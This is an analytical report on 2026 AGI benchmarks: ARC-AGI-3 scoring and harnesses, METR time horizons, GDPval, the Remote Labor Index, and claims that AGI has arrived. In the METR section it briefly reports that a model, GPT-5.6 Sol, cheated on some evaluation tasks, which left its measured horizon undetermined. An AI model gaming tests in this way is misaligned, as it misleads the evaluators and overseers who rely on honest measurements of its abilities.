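A narrow system can do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The model can't translate a sentence or add up a shopping bill. Its skill was limited even on grid puzzles, since it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

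### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A language model plays as an agent, meaning it acts, sees the result and then chooses its next action.

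A player might see a grid with a small blue square, some walls and a yellow ring. They press each key and find that four of them move the square. After a few collisions, they work out that walls stop the square and that touching a red tile rotates the ring. They guess that the aim is to get the square into the ring through its open side, and plan a route. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the abilities used here exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 mainly tested modelling, because their puzzles came with all the information and a stated aim.

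Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation put the games through several checks before accepting them:

- Programs pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and the foundation required that they never got past a level other than the first.
- To check that two games were really different, it tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games were probably too similar.
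- The games use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a key or a green light.

The second check uses the idea of compression from the argument about lookup tables. If two games share a short solution, a player who has learned one game has already learned most of the other.

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its contest. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. The official scores come from the semi-private set.

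### The human baseline and the scoring rule

The foundation tested 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public with no special skills made 2,893 attempts. Participants earned \$115–\$140 for a 90-minute session, plus \$5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. Ten people tried each game that the foundation considered, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

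For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the middle one as the baseline, $h$. If an AI uses $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2.$$

An AI that matches the baseline scores 1, or 100%. One that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio means that a program that tries everything earns almost nothing. The limit of 1.15 stops a clever shortcut on one level from making up for failures elsewhere. (As printed, the formula lets a level score up to 132%, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.)

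Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and one and a half times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.44}{15} \approx 0.19,$$

or 19%. No AI can score more than the weighted share of levels it finished, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

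### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a player who finished only the introductory level of each at the human pace would score 6.7%. So these models either rarely got past the introductory level or wasted many moves on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from early May, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

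Scores began to climb in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, and fifteen days later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one setting, so it may have been capable of a higher score.

The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory during a test. The table separates results for the foundation's own Standard harness from those for the Provider Adapter, which uses features the model's developer designed.

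| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
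| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the Standard score for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's list of results gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2, 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, without naming the harness. These three scores must have come from the adapter, because Faisal gives 81.2% as the highest Standard score by any model.

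Comparing a score from the adapter with one from the Standard harness exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% from the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

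### The two harnesses and what the gap shows about memory

In the Standard harness, the model sees the current grid and any notes it wrote for itself, but not the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. A person in this position would make each move with no memory of the game beyond their own notes.

The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, it replaces the older parts with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. Neither feature is specific to games.

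The adapter came out of a dispute in July. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with these two features switched on and got 38.3%, more than Opus 5's 30.16%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the foundation's harness as intentionally generic, with no tools or special features, while commercial developers tune a harness to each model. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, not the threefold increase in the title. OpenAI probably measured both of its own figures on another set of games, perhaps the easier public ones, so its 38.3% is not strictly comparable with the official scores.

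The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by distinguishing general settings from custom harnesses. He accepted settings that any paying user can switch on and that nobody developed for the test, but rejected harnesses built to beat the test or containing knowledge of its format.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness, software that guides a model, while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness supplied a method that suited some games, so the people who wrote it deserve much of the credit for the gain.

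The adapter raised Astra's average score across all 55 semi-private games to nearly 100%, which a method suited to only a few games couldn't do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra with the adapter and no hidden reasoning scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Its main limitation in the Standard harness was therefore its memory of the game, since it could work out the rules when it kept its earlier work.

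Oddly, Astra scored higher in the Standard column with no hidden reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), which fits this reading. The foundation doesn't explain the difference, but the Standard harness keeps the visible reply and discards hidden reasoning. With hidden reasoning switched off, a model has to do its thinking in the reply, where the harness preserves it. Astra may have scored higher because it kept more of its earlier thinking, even though it did less thinking overall.

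On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and the common interface makes it easier to compare models from different companies. But the people who set the baseline kept their memories from one move to the next, so it seems odd to compare them with a model whose memory the tester erases. The adapter score is fairer for comparing a person with a complete system. The Standard score is more useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well a model decides what is worth writing down. Models are getting better at that as well. Fable 5.2 lost only about 17 points without the adapter, compared with 36 for Astra at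 the same maximum effort.

Neither harness tests long-term storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. The adapter preserves what a model works out during one game, which takes a person several minutes to play. A perfect score does not show whether the model would play the second game better after playing the first, or remember either of them a week later.

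### How Astra played

In the Standard harness, Astra's notes for itself were short and looked like algebra. In a game that involved lengthening and shortening coloured mechanisms, it wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and more compact. Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra, including equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

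Astra's notes are better evidence than its score that it worked out rules. They record the player's position in a game that didn't exist when the model was trained, and replaying stored moves wouldn't require that information. Notes can mislead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did, but in the Standard harness Astra had nothing else to carry forward, so wrong notes would have led to wrong moves.

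ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict where patrols would go, and check those predictions against what happened on the screen. People in the tests had no such tools, so the result reflects both the model and its tools.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. This surprised the foundation, which had expected that an AI might finish the games but would need to explore far more than a person. Instead, models tended either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and use about as few actions as people do.

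The comparison somewhat favors the model. Each action took a person almost no effort, and the payment rewarded solving games within a 90-minute session, so a sensible player would press keys freely to see what happened. A few did restart levels to find tidier solutions. Astra could reason at length before every move without losing any score. People would probably have used fewer actions if their bonus had depended on it, though it is hard to believe that this alone would have halved the number. OpenAI notes that models don't learn how the test scores them, so Astra wasn't deliberately trying to use few actions either.

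### Good at the puzzles, lost in the games

Several models that have nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 can hardly play ARC-AGI-3 at all. ARC Prize's list includes these:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | Inception | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
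| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 87.5% | 67.1% | 2.11% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they were close on ARC-AGI-2, with 83.9% and 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small 2.55%, a gap that their puzzle scores would not have predicted.

The harness could explain some of this gap, since the list doesn't show which one was used for each score. But the adapter can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 5 reached 30% before the foundation introduced the adapter. The games also need abilities that the puzzles don't, such as deciding what to try and guessing the aim. And if a developer has trained a model on huge numbers of grid puzzles, its ARC-AGI-1 score will overstate its skill with anything else. Both the games' extra demands and this kind of training probably affect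 the scores of the four models in the table.

For people, the three tests seem to differ mainly in how long they take: half a minute for an ARC-AGI-1 task, five minutes for ARC-AGI-2 and around eight for a game. But a model can score high on one test and near zero on the next, even though the same foundation designed all three to measure the same thing.

### Objections

ARC Prize acknowledges that the format is narrow. Every game uses a small grid and a few controls. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, there is always a way to win, and players can tell when they have won. Someone organising a school trip has none of these guarantees, because parents change their minds and nobody confirms that the plan is correct. Success in 55 such games is good evidence that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar closed system, but only weak evidence that it can do open-ended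 work.

Developers may have trained their models for these games. The foundation's account of how models beat ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 would apply here too. Any laboratory could have generated thousands of imitation games after March and trained a model on them. The private games use mechanics that are mostly missing from the public ones, which makes this harder but not impossible. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra offers no evidence either way on whether OpenAI trained it like this.

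Systems built for the test have done well. A small network that learned which actions would change the screen won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. In the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Tufa Labs prepared for this one kind of task and scored above Astra's Standard score, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove breadth by itself. Astra's score means more because the same model also does mathematics, programming and office work, but the evidence for that comes from other tests.

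Targeted training also matters to Chollet's measure. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves an AI makes in a game, which are just part of its experience. If a model had practised on a million similar games, Chollet's formula would add that practice to the denominator, but the benchmark would ignore it. Even a model with no such practice has been trained on far more text than any person has read. An AI can therefore beat people on ARC-AGI-3 without being more intelligent in Chollet's 2019 sense. The designers rely on the games being so new that outside knowledge hardly helps, but outsiders cannot check this for a model whose training data is secret.

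One objection to Astra's result is that it cost too much. Its run at maximum effort with the adapter cost \$17,332, or about \$315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 25 times as much. The foundation also puts the cost of the electricity a brain uses at 0.067 cents a game, but the testers' pay is the better comparison because the price of using a model covers much more than electricity. Cost matters for whether the system is useful. It matters for generality only if computing power is one of the resources an efficient learner should save, and the foundation chose to count actions instead. Prices have also been falling fast, so this objection may not last long.

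**The human baseline is questionable** and has already changed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline in March was the second-best of ten players, whereas the foundation's April paper uses the middle player among those who completed the level. Suppose the second-best player took 20 actions and the middle one took 30. An AI that took 30 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change could hardly matter for models that scored under 1%, because most of them weren't finishing levels, but it matters more for claims that an AI has beaten people.

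Each level's ranking also leaves out people who gave up on it, so on hard levels the middle player is more successful than the typical person. This makes the standard harder for an AI to meet, and helps offset the advantage Astra gets from not having its thinking time counted. The baseline can rest on as few as two players, since only two people need to finish a game.

An opposite bias favors people. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and chose 135, partly because people could finish them, so we would expect people to do well. The games can show that a model lacks something that people have, as they did in March, but they aren't designed to find things that models can learn and people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that people define generality by what humans can do applies more to these games than to most tests.

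The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's result, it called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation, but repeated that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported only that the model "saturates" the benchmark, with a score of 99.9%. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports it hopes to launch in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the discovery of rules that a game designer has already written.

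## Long tasks and paid work

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person about eight minutes, and the player can always tell when it is won. Most jobs last far longer and end less clearly. A language model that only replies to prompts would do such jobs poorly even if every reply were excellent. It does nothing until someone prompts it, it keeps no record of a conversation after it ends, and its conversations don't change its parameters. It also can't check whether its advice worked, so it can't correct a mistake unless the user comes back and reports it.

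### One office task, done two ways

Suppose the manager of a small firm asks a chatbot to help her chase unpaid invoices at the start of every month. It has no access to her accounts, so it writes a polite reminder with gaps for the name and the amount. She pastes in a list of unpaid invoices, and the chatbot picks out the four that are overdue and writes a good email for each, which she sends. One email comes back undelivered, another goes to a customer who paid yesterday, and a third goes to a customer who has an agreement to pay on the 15th. None of this information reaches the chatbot, and next month she has to start again.

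In an agent loop, the harness gives the same model a list of tools it may use, such as the accounts, the bank records, the mail program and a file of notes. At each turn the model outputs either a request to use a tool or a final message. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

1. On the first working day of the month, a timer starts the harness, which puts the manager's standing instructions and last month's notes into the prompt.
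2. The model requests the unpaid invoices and finds four overdue. The notes mention Brandt's agreement, so it leaves Brandt out.
3. It requests the latest bank transactions, sees yesterday's payment and leaves that customer out too.
4. It sends the other two reminders, and one bounces.
5. It searches the firm's old emails, finds that the customer's bookkeeper has changed, and sends the reminder to the new one.
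6. It adds the new address to the notes and sends the manager a summary.

The timer starts the work, the notes carry facts from month to month, and the tools let the model check the bank and see that an email bounced. None of these is a sign of generality by itself. A scripted program could also run every month and email everyone on the list, but it would chase Brandt unless somebody had written a rule about Brandt. In step 5, the model had no rule to follow and had to work out that old emails might contain a newer address.

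Longer jobs give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, a job of 100 steps succeeds only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, that rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. Early agents were bad at repairing their mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business that a model has to run for a long time. In the 2025 test, every model had some runs that fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection to the limit on how much text the model could take in, so raising that limit would probably not have prevented them.

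### Learning after deployment

The loop doesn't change the model. Each month, the model starts with no memory of Brandt and relies on good notes from earlier work.

Continuing to train a model on the work it does could help it learn, but could also damage its older skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that networks trained on one new thing after another lose older skills, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". The same parameters serve many skills, so an adjustment that helps with invoices can damage translation. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material with the new, but this takes a lot of computing. Deployed models therefore still lack anything like a person's ability to keep learning. They also need far more material for their initial training. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a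 thousand to ten thousand times as many.

How much this matters depends on the work. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, and they were enough for Claude Fable 5.2 to score 81% on ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning. They work poorly for skill, which is often hard to put into words. A bookkeeper with ten years' experience may sense from the wording of an email that a customer is about to go bankrupt, but couldn't write down how. An agent can also store only what it recognised as worth storing, and it has to reread the file every time. GPT-5's zero for long-term storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery reflects the same weakness.

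### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. This differs from how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

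METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get the number.

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and software can check whether the result is right.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
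3. The model tries every task six times in an agent loop. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results.

The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

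METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people a little over two hours, but its chances varied from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured some of the models. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of a little over five hours. On the new set, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours.

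After that, METR began to run out of long tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

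### How far to trust the number

In March METR (2026) reviewed its own method, using Opus 4.6 as the main example. Most of METR's tasks are private, but solutions to about 15% are public. When METR excluded those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks, a type of work Opus 4.6 seems to be good at generally. METR therefore took the drop as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

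Failing a few easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it has to slope more gently to allow for those failures, and a gentler slope extends further toward long tasks. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled from a little over an hour.

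The human times are uncertain too. METR measured people's times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rates at eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Its review found that even a measured time could easily be three times too long or too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. The trend could still be biased if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, because the error would then grow with task length, but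 this has not been tested.

The growth in time horizons is well established, but their length is known only roughly. A long horizon is evidence of how well a system performs in one area, not of how broad its abilities are. METR found similar growth in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

### Work that software can't check

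METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete, the worker needs no knowledge of the company, and a program checks whether the result is right. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release with five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed on November 20 with a larger update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth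 continued on work that software can check, but models were weaker on the rest. They rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, though the staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of tasks in the company's researchers' work that agents completed alone rose between March and October.

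| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's tasks give 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

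Naam's low figures look about right. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October percentages above, reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about a quarter of an hour. His comparison with the high figures is less fair. Those are extrapolated from a general index of model ability, because METR's tasks aren't long enough to measure the newest models. METR also times people who are new to a project, and they can take up to ten times as long as an insider. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the high figures three or four times the low ones. Vague requests and broken tools could explain part of that gap, though Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure for both. Even so, it is a serious mistake to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a day and a half of an employee's work.

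The gap remains with the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the group's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the group's general index of ability.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other researchers compare finished products instead of timing tasks. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks, each of which asks for a product an employer would pay for, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared a model's product with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the expert in just under half of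 the comparisons, roughly three times the rate of models a year earlier.

This evaluation covers far more kinds of work than METR's tasks, and expert judges can notice faults that an automatic check would miss, though the judges sometimes disagreed. Claims that models do the work a hundred times faster and more cheaply are based only on the time and money spent running the model, and leave out the time someone spends explaining the task and checking the result. A win rate also counts a slightly dull memo and a memo with an invented figure as equal losses, though only the second could lead to a lawsuit.

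The newest results come from a successor, GDPval v2, which OpenAI built from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra in November and generated 22% fewer tokens. This compares two models, so it can't show how close either is to the professionals.

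Other tests in the same announcement are stricter about mistakes. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives zero on its main measure to any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. In AA-AnalystAgent, a model uses real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as how much California's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care, spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five of its attempts. An employer would care more about that figure than about an average, because an average doesn't show how often the model gets the same question right every time.

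The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. On average, the projects took the freelancers about 29 hours and cost about \$630. An agent gets the client's original brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

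Agents of about the same date came close to experts in GDPval but failed almost completely in the freelance test. The freelance projects were longer, and many needed drawings, sound or video in formats that agents handled badly. The standards also differed, because a model can win in GDPval by producing something better than an expert's imperfect work, while a freelance client needs a usable product, such as an animation file that plays.

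### Ability or practice?

A system that does acceptable work in law, finance, design and programming is broad in the ordinary sense. These tests are good evidence that it is useful, but much weaker evidence about why it succeeds. A developer who wants a higher score can hire accountants and lawyers to write thousands of similar tasks, then train a model on them. If the model then does well, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether it can work out unfamiliar problems or whether few of the problems are still unfamiliar to it.

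Models may do better at some kinds of work because they have had more practice at them. Training that rewards correct results works best where software can check those results, as in coding and mathematics, where models have improved most. Software can't check the choice of a research direction, and models lag there. But work on the code that serves models to users was among the kinds OpenAI's agents did worst, even though software can test much of that code. Another obstacle is probably that some work requires unwritten knowledge of a large, messy system.

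It hardly matters to an employer which explanation is right, as long as next year's work resembles this year's, but it can affect whether a system counts as general. A definition that counts tasks would call a system that has practised 44 occupations broad, however it gained its skills. Because practice can produce skill in those 44, Chollet's definition instead considers how much help the system needs with a forty-fifth.

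### Screens and robots

Work at a computer also involves clicking through programs designed for people. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent operates ordinary software through its screens and menus. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra as 72.6%. Screen use adds more breadth than a single tool does, because an agent that can use a screen can in principle use any program, even an old stock-control system that no developer will ever connect to an agent. An agent that fails a quarter of the time still needs somebody to watch it, especially if the program can send money.

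Physical work would add more breadth, but AI is much weaker at it. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots had a success rate of only 12% on real household tasks, while agents' scores on software benchmarks rose sharply.

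## Expert judgement: has AGI arrived?

No accepted test can settle whether AGI has arrived, so people turn to experts. Unlike a test score, an expert's verdict shows what an informed person believes after weighing many results, and it depends on which definition of AGI that person uses.

### The argument from language

In the best-known early claim that AGI had arrived, a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that although developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next word, much as they train a chess program on chess, the model needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to do it well. For example, the word that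 follows "She left the ice cubes in the sun and they" depends on what happens to ice. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities.

People don't seem to work this way. Someone who loses the use of words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. He makes a good case that models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. His argument doesn't cover how well they do them, which he treats as a separate matter, or whether they can keep learning after training.

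### The Nature comment

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and concluded that current language models have it "by reasonable standards". According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they require strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

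Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two, and point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

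Much of the comment answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of the answers.

- **Models make things up.** People also have false memories and state them confidently.
- **Models act only when someone prompts them.** So did the Oracle of Delphi, and a source of accurate answers would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.
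- **Models have no bodies.** People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio.
- **Models need far more examples than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year.

The chess answer works if intelligence means current skill. If both masters had to learn a new game, the faster learner would probably have the advantage. Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous also found the answer about bodies inconsistent. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it bias when a critic requires something humans can do.

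A bigger problem is that Olympiad medals and good conversation don't show that a model can do almost all human cognitive tasks, as the comment's definition requires. One such task is remembering next month what a colleague explained today, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. Chen's fallback argument is that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current models. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, which supports him, but that person couldn't do almost all human cognitive tasks and so wouldn't meet the comment's definition.

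### Claims from the industry

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made his first widely reported claim that AGI had arrived, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman suggested that an AI able to run a technology company worth more than \$1 billion would count as AGI, and Huang answered that this had already happened. According to Geo News (2026), he meant something like an agent that creates a short-lived app with millions of users. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September, even an AI-built billion-dollar business was still "a hypothetical", according to the technology analyst Gil Luria, who was interviewed for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

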